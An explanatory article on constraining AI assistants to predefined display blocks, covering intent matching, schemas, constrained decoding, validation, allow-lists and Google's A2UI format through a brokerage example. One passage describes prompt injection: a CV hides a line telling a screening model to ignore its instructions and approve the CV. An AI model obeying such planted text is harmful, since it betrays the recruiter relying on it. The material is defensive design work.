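# Predefined output blocks as a safety constraint on AI assistants

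## What a fixed-block assistant is

A fixed-block assistant is a program that accepts requests in ordinary language but can display its results only in blocks. A block is an interactive component, such as a chart, table, card or form, that developers built and approved in advance. A language model interprets the request, and software following rules that programmers wrote decides what can appear on the screen. The restriction is a safety measure because users never see the model's sentences, so a false one cannot mislead them.

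Suppose a customer of a fictional brokerage opens the firm's assistant and types, "How have my technology shares done against the S&P 500 this year?" The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies, and investors often compare their own results with it. The assistant shows a chart with two lines, one for the customer's technology shares and one for the index, both starting from zero in January. The customer can point at a line to read the value on a given day, or pick another period from a menu. The assistant adds no written commentary. Real products come close to this. According to Praissman (2026) in *IBKR Toolbox*, Ask IBKR answers a typed question about last month's performance with an interactive graph and tables.

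A chatbot would have answered the same question in prose. With access to the account, it might have written that the shares rose 14 per cent against 9 per cent for the index, that chip makers accounted for most of the lead, and that the customer could think about spreading the risk. This is free-text generation, in which the model composes the answer word by word and the user reads it as written. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a service of this kind, which lets US users connect their financial accounts and ask, for example, how their portfolio is allocated. ChatGPT can explain trade-offs, such as moving idle cash into an account that pays more interest, and it may cite the account data behind an answer. OpenAI warns that the AI can make mistakes. Unlike the imagined prose answer, the chart gives only the figures, because the brokerage built no block for causes or advice.

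Unlike an ordinary brokerage website, a fixed-block assistant lets customers ask an open question in a single sentence, but it still chooses its answers from a closed list. Van Dam (2025), in *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, points out that graphical interfaces rely heavily on closed questions, where the user picks from a short list of options. The short list ensures that the program can deliver whatever the user picks, but a request with several conditions then takes many filters and clicks. Van Dam's example is a search for last month's documents by either of two colleagues that mention both "budget" and "forecast", which is easy to say but awkward to do with filters and clicks.

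### How a language model writes, and how it goes wrong

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model predicts the most likely next token from the text so far, then repeats. This procedure does not include looking up facts such as a share price. If the application has placed the right figures in the model's input, the model may well copy them correctly, but it can also produce "14 per cent" because a number of that size fits the sentence.

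Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it in nearly the same way and includes misleading as well as inaccurate information. Readers of a chatbot's answer have difficulty spotting hallucinations because an invented percentage looks just like a correct one.

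Prompt injection has a different cause, which is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from its assigned task. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applicants. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens with no firm boundary between them, so the hidden line can work as an instruction. A brokerage assistant that reads news articles about the customer's companies would have the same weakness.

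### The four steps from question to chart

The model first interprets the request by matching it to an intent, one of the finite list of request types that the assistant supports. Here that is a comparison of performance. The model also picks out the settings, the values a block needs before the software can show it: an account, a group of shares, a benchmark and a period. "This year" has to become a period that the chart accepts, and since the customer named no account, the model or a default rule has to supply one.

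In the second step the model produces a structured output. It writes a short record in place of a sentence:

```
block:      comparison_chart
account:    all
holdings:   technology
benchmark:  S&P 500
period:     year_to_date
```

This record must follow a schema, a machine-readable set of rules for which fields and values an output may contain. Here, the schema might require exactly these five fields and accept only benchmarks from the firm's own list. Ordinary software then validates the finished record against the schema and rejects it if it contains an unknown benchmark or an extra field. Some systems also use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating tokens that would break the schema.

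In the third step, ordinary software, not the model, reads the customer's holdings from the firm's records and the prices from a market feed, then calculates the returns. Filling a block with values fetched this way, rather than with values from the model, is called data binding. In the fourth step, the renderer, the software that turns a validated output into what the user sees, draws the two lines and adds the title and labels that the developers wrote.

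The first two steps therefore use a language model, often in a single pass, and the last two use ordinary software. Li, Jiang and Selvaraj (2025), in *Portal UX Agent*, express the same division in two equations. Their system, built at Microsoft, turns a written description into a web page such as a dashboard:

*c* = *f*(*s*),  *y* = *g*(*c*)

Here *s* is the user's request, *f* is the language model, *c* is the structured output, *g* is the renderer and *y* is the finished screen. The system rejects or repairs any *c* that does not satisfy the schema. The renderer is deterministic, so the same *c* always gives the same *y*. For the brokerage, the renderer also takes the fetched data *d*, so the screen is *g*(*c*, *d*). The model can affect the screen only through *c*, whose five fields cannot hold a percentage, a link or a message from an attacker. The model could still choose the wrong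 benchmark because of an injected instruction or because it misread the question.

### Degrees of output freedom

Designers can give a model more or less say over the screen. The table lists six degrees, each with an example from the brokerage.

| Degree | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten answers | Which stored reply to show | "Open the Performance tab to see your returns", a sentence the firm wrote |
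| One block with settings | The block and its settings | The chart of technology shares against the S&P 500 for this year |
| Several blocks arranged by the model | The blocks, their settings and their order | The same chart above a table of the customer's technology shares |
| Blocks with text fields the model fills | The same, plus some of the words | The same chart under a heading from the model, "Tech beats the market" |
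| Interface code written by the model | Layout, behaviour and words | A new web page with a slider that replays the year week by week |
| Free text | Every word of the answer | A paragraph about the returns and the reasons for them |

Fixed-block designs differ greatly in how many outputs they allow. Suppose the comparison chart accepts three choices of account, eleven industry sectors, five benchmarks and six periods. For a given customer on a given day, the model can then show 3 × 11 × 5 × 6 = 990 different charts, and the firm can test every one with a script. If the model may place four such charts on a screen, in any order and with repeats, there are 990⁴, or about 960 billion, possible screens. That is too many to check, even though the developers approved each chart. If the model can also write a ten-word heading from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the heading alone has 10⁴⁰ possible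 wordings, many of them nonsense and some of them plausible but false.

In its strict form, the constraint covers prewritten answers and single blocks with settings. It extends to several blocks only if their arrangement doesn't imply anything beyond what each block shows. Two charts placed side by side, for example, suggest a comparison, which is misleading if one covers a month and the other a year. If the model fills in text fields, hallucinations can appear on the screen again, however good the rest of the block is.

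Interface code and free text have no clear order at the least restricted end of the scale. A web page written by a model can contain any sentence that a chat answer can, and it can also execute code, so it is less restricted in terms of security. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a generated form that submits the user's data to an unexpected address, and recommends that models choose from a curated library of components. *Generative UI* (2026) takes the opposite position, treating the usual chat answer (text with simple formatting such as headings and lists) as too static and templates as too confining, and has the model build the complete interface.

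Huang (2026), in *Shorter Is Not Cheaper*, separates systems in which the model writes a complete web page from those in which it chooses components from a catalog, which lists the blocks an application can render and the properties each one accepts. Both approaches are widely used. Gemini's generative interfaces belong to the first group, and Claude builds its in-chat visuals with HTML, the language of web pages. The second group includes A2UI, which Google presented in *Introducing A2UI* (2025) as a format for requesting approved components. Huang also places ChatGPT's Intelligent UI in this group based on its announcement, since OpenAI has not published the underlying format. *ABRA* (2026) makes much the same distinction and adds that in a generated interface, the code fixes what each control does, so changing a control's behavior means generating the interface again.

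An assistant can have a catalog of predefined blocks without being a fixed-block assistant, because it may also write free text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Intelligent UI, introduced on 7 October, combines text with visuals and interactive elements such as calculators and bill splitters, and can answer in plain text when that works best. The model still writes sentences for the user. ChatGPT's finance service likewise has a dashboard with set widgets for spending, net worth and portfolio distribution, next to a chat that answers in free text. One product can therefore combine several degrees of constraint, and its safety properties differ from one part of the screen to another.

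### A restriction outside the model

The constraint is part of the AI system rather than the AI model. Bengio and colleagues define a system as one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface. The catalog, the schema and the renderer are components of this kind. They change what can reach the user but not the model's training or dispositions. If the brokerage connected the same model to an ordinary chat window, the customer would get the paragraph of prose, with any errors the model was already prone to.

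Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that some outputs become more likely than others. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one failure does not leave users unprotected. Fixed blocks are a deployment safeguard. Developers can add them to a well-trained model, and they keep working if the training missed something. David C recommends defending against prompt injection with safeguards of this type, which are deterministic, sit outside the model and limit what the system can do. A firm can also test a renderer like any other software and keep using it after replacing the model.

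Fixed blocks protect only the channel they control. If the brokerage also let its model place trades or send emails, restricting the display would not limit either. OpenAI's finance service has the reverse arrangement, in which it cannot move money, pay bills or make trades, but its model is free to write about all three. Limiting both what an assistant displays and what it does requires two separate restrictions.

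### Precursors

Fixed replies are older than language models. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes rule-based chatbots that follow a decision tree or look for keywords, then return a preset response. Many show a menu with options such as checking a balance or making a payment. These chatbots can give only the answers their developers stored, and customers may need to use the right phrase to get one. The bureau received complaints from people who got stuck in loops when their problem was outside the chatbot's range. Wolfram Alpha, an online service that opened in May 2009, allowed freer input. It accepts a typed question, computes the answer from stored data and shows the result in labelled panels, including one with the software's interpretation of the question. A fixed-block assistant also uses prepared replies and panels, but a language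 model interprets the question. The brokerage customer can ask about "my tech stuff since January" and still get the chart, if the model matches those words to the right block.

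## Matching a free-form request to a block

A fixed-block assistant shows the right chart only if the model interprets the question correctly. If the model picks the wrong benchmark index, the software fetches accurate prices for that index and charts them correctly. The blocks don't prevent this error, so developers have to prevent or catch it when the model interprets the request.

### From the question to a record

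Suppose the brokerage supports forty intents, such as listing holdings, showing dividends and comparing performance, each with its own block. In the customer's question about technology shares, the phrase "done against the S&P 500" matches the intent of comparing performance, so the model chooses the comparison chart.

The customer named two of the chart's four settings outright, the sector and the benchmark. "This year" is less clear, because the chart offers both the period since 1 January and the past twelve months. People usually mean the calendar year so far, so the model writes `year_to_date`.

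The customer didn't mention an account. Suppose there are two, one taxable and one for retirement, and the chart can show either or both. The firm can fill the gap with a default, such as both accounts together, or the assistant can ask. Leaving the gap to the model is risky, because models tend to guess. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, point to research that traces the habit to next-token training, which teaches a model to fill in a missing value rather than ask for it. When van Dam tested xLAM-2-32B, an open model, it invented values for optional fields with no basis in the user's words. It is safer for the model to leave the account out and for the firm's software to add the default. The model then writes this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

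```json
{
  "block": "comparison_chart",
  "holdings": "technology",
  "benchmark": "S&P 500",
  "period": "year_to_date"
}
```

The software adds `"account": "all"` and validates the completed record.

The same procedure works for payments. According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the bank's assistant Erica has more than 700 intents and turns a typed request to send Jorge $20 for lunch into a filled-in payment for the customer to confirm.

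### Three ways to find the intent

A trained classifier is a small model that assigns each request one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled example requests for every intent. It classifies a request within milliseconds, but it needs many examples and cannot output a label that was missing from its training data.

Another method compares text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores embeddings of a few example requests for each intent, computes one for the new request and picks the intent with the closest example. It usually measures closeness as the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*:

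cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Adding an intent takes only a few new examples. However, requests on the same topic can lie close together even when they need different blocks. For example, "Which technology shares do I own?" needs a table and "How have my technology shares done?" needs a chart, but both are about technology shares.

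With function calling, developers declare each block to a language model as a function, with a name, a description in plain words and the settings it accepts. The model reads these declarations along with the request, then writes a function's name and the values for its settings. It finds the intent and the settings in one pass, whereas the other two methods find only the intent and need a separate component for the settings.

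Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested how well the three approaches choose an intent. Their classifier was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained on labelled requests. Their large language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of intents but no examples. They used two public test sets: ATIS, with 893 test requests about flights, and CLINC150, with 150 intents from ten domains plus 1,000 requests that fit none of those intents.

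| Test | Trained classifier | Embeddings | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ATIS | 95.9% | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy on CLINC150 | 89.1% | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 58.1% | not reported | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on 75 intents absent from training | 0% | not reported | 93.9% |
| Median time per request | 2.4 ms | not reported | 981 ms |

The classifier clearly scored highest on ATIS, where it had nearly 5,000 training examples from a narrow field. The language model scored lower partly because ATIS uses odd compound labels, such as "flight+airfare", and the model often gave a plausible combination that was not in the answer key. On CLINC150 the classifier and the language model were statistically tied, although the language model had seen no examples. The embedding method's score depended heavily on the number of stored examples. With five per intent, it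 fell to 64.2 per cent on CLINC150 and 28.1 per cent on ATIS.

The zero in the table comes from a test in which Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary applications and trained the classifier on one of them. A brokerage that adds a block every month would face a milder version of this problem, because each new block would require new labels and retraining. With a language model, the brokerage would only have to write another declaration. Rodrigues and Vas also suggest a hybrid where a fast classifier handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model.

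Van Dam warned in 2025 that language models choose badly from long lists of functions and favour the one at the top. But when Patel, Sen and colleagues added irrelevant functions until the model had 128 to choose from, accuracy fell by only 2.3 per cent on average (*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, 2026). Their extra functions came from unrelated domains, however, and forty brokerage blocks would be harder to tell apart.

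### Requests that no block can answer

Suppose the customer asks, "Should I sell my technology shares?" The brokerage has no block for advice, so the request is out of scope. A classifier that scores forty intents and takes the highest score will still pick one, probably the intent for the comparison chart, since the request mentions technology shares. If the chart shows the shares outperforming the index, the customer may take it as advice to hold.

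The list of intents therefore needs a "no match" option. When it is selected, the renderer shows a prewritten reply listing the topics the assistant covers. In a classifier, this option is one more label, trained on examples of unrelated requests. With embeddings, developers set a minimum similarity below which nothing matches. With function calling, they declare a "no match" function or let the model call no function. Van Dam describes a compromise in which a banking app shows a map of branches to a user who wants to talk to somebody at the counter, and tells the user that it is doing so.

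A block's settings also need a "none of these" option. If the customer asks for a comparison with inflation, the comparison chart is the right block, but inflation isn't one of its five benchmarks. If the schema requires one of the five, the model has to pick a wrong benchmark.

In the Rodrigues and Vas test, the language model caught 856 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and the classifier caught 581. Judging by their scores, the language model also wrongly turned away about 160 of the 4,500 requests that had an intent, compared with about 10 for the classifier. The brokerage's situation favours the language model, because an irrelevant chart can mislead, while a wrongly refused question is an annoyance.

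Near misses are much harder to detect than requests on unrelated subjects. For *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 Chinese requests designed to trigger a wrong function call. Some needed no function, some needed a different one, and some went just beyond what the function could do. Five leading models made a wrong call on between 19 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 33 per cent (GPT-5.4) of them. With a larger share of easy requests, the error rates fell to between 4 and 13 per cent.

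Training a model to decline can also make it decline requests it should handle. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small open model on public data that contained many stock refusals, and it largely stopped calling functions. Its accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of function calling, fell from 88.0 to 31.4 per cent. Filtering the refusals out of the training data raised it to 84.8 per cent. A firm that trains its own model should therefore test it both on requests it should decline and on ordinary ones.

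### Combined requests and follow-ups

A customer may ask two questions at once, such as "How have my technology shares done against the S&P 500, and what dividends did I get?" A classifier that returns one label misses one of them. A language model can return two records, one for each block, and models now do this well. Patel and colleagues gave 14 models 32 tasks that each required 7 to 48 independent calls, and ten models completed every task.

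The difficult case is a request that is only partly in scope, such as the same comparison followed by "and should I sell?" If the assistant shows only the chart, the customer may take it as the answer to both questions. A better design shows the "no match" reply beside the chart.

Follow-up messages leave out most of the request. "And last year?" doesn't specify an intent, sector or benchmark, so the software has to send the model the previous record along with the new message. The model then returns the same record with its period set to `previous_year`. The meaning of a request can also depend on which screen is open. In van Dam's banking example, "raise the amount to 40" changes a payment on the transfer screen and a credit limit on the card screen.

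The software also has to determine whether the customer is correcting a request or adding one. Van Dam adds a field to the record for this. After "Transfer 40 to Robert", "No, to Robin" should change the existing transfer, while "Also transfer 50 to Mary" should set `isNewTransfer` to true and open a second one. The brokerage could use such a field to decide whether last year's chart replaces the current one or appears below it. If the customer changes the period from the chart's menu, the software has to record that too, or the next follow-up will start from outdated settings.

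### Showing a block or asking first

Asking the customer to confirm every request would prevent many errors, but it would make the assistant tedious. Designers can decide when a question is worthwhile by comparing two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the block is the right one, *W* the cost of showing a wrong block and *Q* the cost of asking a question. A correct block costs nothing, so showing the block has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the answer to a question always settles the matter, asking costs *Q*. The assistant should show the block only if

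(1 − *p*) × *W* < *Q*,  which is the same as  *p* > 1 − *Q*/*W*.

If showing a wrong block carries a penalty of 20 and asking a question carries a penalty of 1, the assistant should show the block only when *p*, the probability that it is the right one, exceeds 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. At *p* = 0.97, the expected penalty for showing the block is 0.6, so the assistant should show it. At *p* = 0.90, the expected penalty is 2, so the assistant should ask.

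Customers sometimes choose the wrong option. If they do so 2 per cent of the time, the expected penalty for asking is 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold drops to 0.93. *Value of Information*, a January 2026 framework, covers the general case. The assistant estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it knew the answer to a question. It then subtracts the penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. If there are several possible questions, it picks the one with the largest result.

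A wrong block does less harm when the customer can easily correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats acting at once as more attractive when the user can correct the result than when the action is final. In the brokerage's chart, a customer can fix a wrong period with one tap on a menu. If that lowers the penalty for a wrong block from 20 to 4, the threshold falls to 0.75, and the assistant can reasonably guess. A wrong account is easier to overlook, so the threshold should be higher. When the assistant asks, the question must also be a block, in this case a form with one button per account.

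The assistant can have more than two options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) plots the value of each option as a straight line against *p*. The assistant takes the option whose line is highest at the given *p*, and the thresholds lie where the highest lines cross. For the brokerage, the options could be the chart, a question and the "no match" reply. People seem to weigh the same things when they decide whether to ask a question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) explains human clarification questions through expected regret, which also balances uncertainty against the pressure to act.

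Models do not reliably make this judgement. Kovalenko and Redchych included tasks with ambiguous contact names, and none of their trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant. Developers can implement the simplest part of the rule in ordinary software that prompts the user whenever a required setting is empty and has no default.

### How errors multiply

The customer sees a correct screen only if every step succeeds. Suppose the model finds the right intent 97 per cent of the time, gets all the settings right in 95 per cent of those cases, and the query then fetches the right data 99 per cent of the time. These rates are illustrative. Together they give

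0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.91,

so about one screen in eleven is wrong, although no single step fails more than one time in twenty. The 95 per cent is itself a product. With four settings and independent errors, each setting must be right about 98.7 per cent of the time. The 99 per cent assumes a query that developers wrote in advance, and a model that writes its own database queries may do worse.

A question to the customer can repair a wrong intent or setting but not a faulty query. The *p* in the rule above is therefore 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92 on average. That is below the threshold of 0.95, which might suggest that the assistant should always ask. But an average can hide large differences between requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 80 are clear and the model reads them correctly 99 per cent of the time, while 20 are vague and it reads them correctly 65 per cent of the time. With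 the same costs of 20 and 1, and leaving out query errors, the three policies compare as follows:

- Always showing the block costs 80 × 0.01 × 20 + 20 × 0.35 × 20 = 156.
- Always asking costs 100.
- Asking only about the vague requests costs 16 + 20 = 36.

The saving depends on telling clear requests from vague ones. A model's stated confidence is not enough to separate them until developers have checked it against the actual error rate on a sample of past requests.

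### How accurate current models are

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes the usual benchmark for function calling, which breaks each call into its parts and compares them with a reference answer. The benchmark also includes cases in which the model should not call any function. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 tasks from its fourth version. They counted a task as correct only if the model made every required call with the right values. With calls written as JSON, accuracy ranged from 66.7 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 86.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 84.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.2 per cent, each with a margin of error of four to five points.

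Some of these errors come from the JSON format rather than from misunderstanding, since GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 82.8 per cent when it wrote its calls as a short Python script. The scoring of such tests can also be wrong. Experts reviewed 200 BFCL runs by one model for *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) and disagreed with the official verdict in 40 of them. Some verdicts had depended on punctuation or on details irrelevant to the task. Patel and colleagues used their own scoring program, so that error rate does not apply to their results, but small gaps between models still mean little.

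Xu and colleagues applied an equally strict standard to 2,500 Chinese requests that did need a function. Success rates ranged from 49 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but the difficulty of the request mattered far more than the choice of model. The five models got 75 to 94 per cent of easy requests right, where the user stated everything directly. They got 32 to 65 per cent right when the request required one step of inference, and 3 to 11 per cent when it required two or more. Every model got time periods wrong more often than any other setting, in 8 to 10 per cent of requests, so "this year" is the part of the brokerage question that most deserves checking.

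Van Dam's test comes closest to a fixed-block assistant, because its functions filled in the fields of an application's screens. Van Dam used 55 requests and six functions, and gave credit for each correct field. Leading commercial models of 2025 scored 95 to 97 per cent in English. At 97 per cent per field, a record with six fields would be entirely right only 83 per cent of the time if errors were independent. Van Dam chose to score each field partly because BFCL's third version never tested whether a model leaves unneeded fields empty. xLAM-2-32B, which ranked second on that version, got only 49 per cent of the fields right in Van Dam's test.

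A brokerage's task is easier than these general tests in one way, because the brokerage knows its own blocks in advance. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks for an office assistant with 18 functions. Its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent on the kinds of task used in training, and from 52 to 81 per cent on new kinds of task with distracting extra functions. Training on a fixed catalog can therefore make up for much of a small model's weakness, if customers ask for roughly what the developers expected.

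The same model can also give different results from one run to the next. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) used 800 of BFCL's multi-turn conversations, and between 22 and 147 of them changed from pass to fail or the reverse when the same open model ran twice under equivalent conditions. A firm that tests its assistant should run each request several times.

### Checking the record against the customer's words

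A record can have a valid form and still contain something the customer never asked for. *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, which Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues presented at a logic conference in June 2026, describes a way to catch some of these errors. In their example, an online shopper types, "Find me blue cashmere coats under €1500 for a business meeting." The language model turns the request into short logical facts, each naming a column of the product table, a comparison and a value. The fact for the colour is `filter_by("color", "eq", "Blue")`, where "eq" stands for "equals". Three similar facts cover the category, the material and the maximum price.

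Ordinary software then checks the facts at three levels. First, it rejects facts with faulty syntax or the wrong number of parts. Next, it matches values to the shop's own options, correcting differences in spelling, and checks that numbers are within the permitted range. Finally, a logic solver tests the facts against a set of rules. For example, every column must exist, and if a value comes from a fixed list, such as a product category, its words must appear in the user's request.

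Suppose the model reads too much into "business meeting" and adds a filter for suits. The shop does sell suits, so an ordinary schema would accept the value, but the solver rejects it because the user never typed "suits". If all the facts pass, the software opens the filter panel and fills in the fields, but only the user can press "Apply Filters".

In the brokerage, the same rule would stop a model from adding a benchmark that the customer had not named. It would also cause false alarms, because a customer might type "my tech stuff" instead of "technology", and `year_to_date` never appears in a normal question. The firm would need a list of synonyms and a separate rule for dates. The software would also have to add the default account after the check, since the customer did not mention it.

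The checks would still miss some errors. If the customer writes "compare with the Nasdaq, not the S&P 500" and the model chooses the S&P 500, the wrong value would pass because its words appear in the request. Alviano and colleagues write that the checks effectively neutralise hallucinations, but they have not yet measured how accurately the system extracts requests. Their design shows that software can detect some unsupported values without a second language model, but not how many it would catch in practice or how many valid requests it would block.

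## Restricting the model's output to approved blocks

A model can interpret the question correctly and still return a record that the software cannot use. It might leave out the period, name a block that doesn't exist, or write "Here is your chart!" in front of the JSON. Developers can use constrained decoding to prevent such outputs as the model writes, or validation to catch them afterwards. The renderer then does its own check.

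### Constrained decoding

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software normally draws the next token from that list. In constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens the schema permits at this point in the record. After `"period": "`, for example, it permits only tokens that begin one of the chart's six periods. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which in simpler notation is

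*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if token *t* is permitted, and *q*(*t*) = 0 if it is not.

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* before the restriction, *q*(*t*) is the probability after it, and *Z* is the sum of *p* over all permitted tokens. Dividing by *Z* makes the permitted tokens' probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each period is a single token, and the model gives `year_to_date` a probability of 0.5, `previous_year` 0.2 and `since_january` 0.3. The chart has no `since_january` period, so that token's probability becomes zero. The remaining probabilities sum to *Z* = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and dividing by *Z* raises them to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

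The software does the same division when no permitted value fits. If the customer asks for a comparison with inflation, the model might give "inflation" a probability of 0.90, the S&P 500 0.06 and the other four benchmarks a total of 0.04. With inflation forbidden, *Z* is only 0.10, and the probability of the S&P 500 rises to 0.60. The finished record looks the same as one from a customer who had named the S&P 500, so the schema needs a "none of these" value. A firm that runs its own model can also log *Z*, since a value of 0.10 means that 90% of the probability was on forbidden tokens. A low *Z* is a reason to ask the customer, but it doesn't prove an error, because sometimes the cause is harmless, such as the spelling "SP500".

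Constrained decoding can also distort the choice between permitted values, because the software looks only one token ahead. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this restriction myopic. Suppose the firm offers the Nasdaq and US bonds as benchmarks but not US inflation. For the start of the value, the model gives "Nasdaq" a probability of 0.4 and "US" 0.6. After "US", it gives "inflation" 0.9 and "bonds" 0.1, so the complete value "US bonds" has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Of the two permitted values, the model should therefore choose "Nasdaq" 87 per cent of the time (0.4 ÷ 0.46). But the software permits "US" as a start and then allows only "bonds" to follow, so the model writes "US bonds" 60 per cent of the time.

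Methods known as grammar-aligned decoding aim for the 87 per cent. Lee and colleagues note that doing this exactly is intractable in general, so the methods approximate it. A brokerage with five benchmarks has an easier option, because its software can compute the probability of each complete value and compare all five.

Constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities. A firm can run the model itself with software such as vLLM, Outlines or Guidance, or use a provider's built-in version, such as OpenAI's structured outputs. The record can still be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

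### Validation, retries and a fallback

Validation works with any model because it starts only when the output is complete. If a record fails, the software can repair it, prompt the model again, or show a preset fallback.

Repairs to the model's output are safe if they don't change its meaning. For example, software can delete a greeting before the JSON or add a missing bracket at the end. Replacing an unknown benchmark with the most similar permitted one is risky because, like constrained decoding, it forces a choice among the permitted options even when none is correct.

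For a retry, the software sends the model its output along with a description of the error. Suppose 4 per cent of records fail. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, two retries would reduce this to 0.04³, or 64 in a million. In practice, some requests fail on every attempt, and if those account for half of the failures, at least 2 per cent of requests still fail after any number of retries. Retries also make the customer wait, so developers usually set a limit. AG2, a framework for building AI agents, validates by default and lets developers set the number of retries. The error message also needs careful wording, because if it lists only the five permitted benchmarks, the model may well replace "inflation" with one of them.

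When the retries run out, the software shows a fallback that doesn't depend on the model. For the brokerage, this could be a prewritten message that something went wrong, with buttons for the most common charts. It should differ from the "no match" reply, because the user may have asked a question the assistant supports.

Developers can combine the two methods. Constrained decoding enforces the format, and validation checks rules that are hard to enforce token by token, such as requiring a start date to come before an end date.

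### The renderer's list of blocks

Suppose all of this fails, and a record arrives that asks for a web page with a login form. The renderer looks up the block's name in a table like this one:

```
comparison_chart  ->  draw_comparison_chart
holdings_table    ->  draw_holdings_table
no_match          ->  show_no_match_reply
```

The table has no entry for `web_page`, so the renderer draws nothing and the software shows the fallback. Such a table is an allow-list, which means that anything not listed is refused. It is more reliable than a list of forbidden items, which would have to include every possible bad output.

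The allow-list is part of a program that the model cannot change, so the model can choose only among the firm's own drawing functions, even if it does not follow its instructions. A line in the prompt such as "use only the approved blocks" only makes other outputs less likely.

The allow-list covers only the names of blocks, so the renderer has to check their settings just as strictly. If a setting accepted any string, the model could again display its own text on the screen.

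### A2UI

One example is A2UI, Google's format for requesting approved components. According to its project page, the output is declarative data, meaning a description of the screen with no executable code. The agent, A2UI's term for the program that contains the model, can request only components from the application's catalog.

The catalog is a JSON Schema document, written in a standard language for describing which JSON a program accepts. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) includes a Basic Catalog of 18 components, such as text, buttons, sliders and cards, but no chart. It expects most finished products to define their own catalog. Google renamed this set from "Standard" to "Basic" because developers already have their own components and don't want new ones. The brokerage would write a catalog with a column for layout, a comparison chart and a holdings table. Part of the chart's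 entry could look like this:

```json
"ComparisonChart": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "component": {"const": "ComparisonChart"},
    "benchmark": {"enum": ["S&P 500", "Nasdaq", "FTSE 100",
                           "MSCI World", "US bonds", "none_of_these"]}
  },
  "required": ["component", "benchmark"]
}
```

The agent uses four main messages to build and change the screen. A "surface" is an area of the screen, such as the space for one answer.

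| Message | What it does |
|---|---|
| `createSurface` | Opens a surface and names its catalog |
| `updateComponents` | Adds or changes components |
| `updateDataModel` | Adds or changes the data that components display |
| `deleteSurface` | Removes the surface |

Suppose the customer asks how the technology shares have done against the S&P 500 this year, and also wants a list of them. Since version 1.0, one message can open the surface and fill it:

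```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "answer_1",
    "catalogId": "brokerage_catalog",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
       "children": ["chart", "table"]},
      {"id": "chart", "component": "ComparisonChart",
       "account": "all", "holdings": "technology",
       "benchmark": "S&P 500", "period": "year_to_date"},
      {"id": "table", "component": "HoldingsTable",
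       "account": "all", "holdings": "technology"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The three components form a flat list. The column refers to the chart and the table by ID instead of containing them. The renderer stores the list, starts at `root` and looks up each child. A2UI (2025) explains in its version 0.8 specification that models make mistakes when they write deeply nested JSON in a single pass, and that a flat list lets them add one component at a time. The renderer can also start drawing before the list is complete.

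The message contains no returns or prices because, in this design, the firm's chart component fetches them. A2UI also lets an agent write values into a component or point to a data store. If the customer then asks "And last year?", the agent sends an `updateComponents` message that replaces the component called `chart` and leaves the table unchanged. The customer can also make changes on the screen, such as picking another period from a menu. A2UI's `sendDataModel` option attaches the surface's current data to every message sent to the agent, so if the menu stores its value in that data, the agent receives the new period with the customer's next question.

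If the model writes "inflation" as the benchmark, validation fails, and the software returns an error in a standard format:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "code": "VALIDATION_FAILED",
    "surfaceId": "answer_1",
    "path": "/components/1/benchmark",
    "message": "Value is not in the list of benchmarks."
  }
}
```

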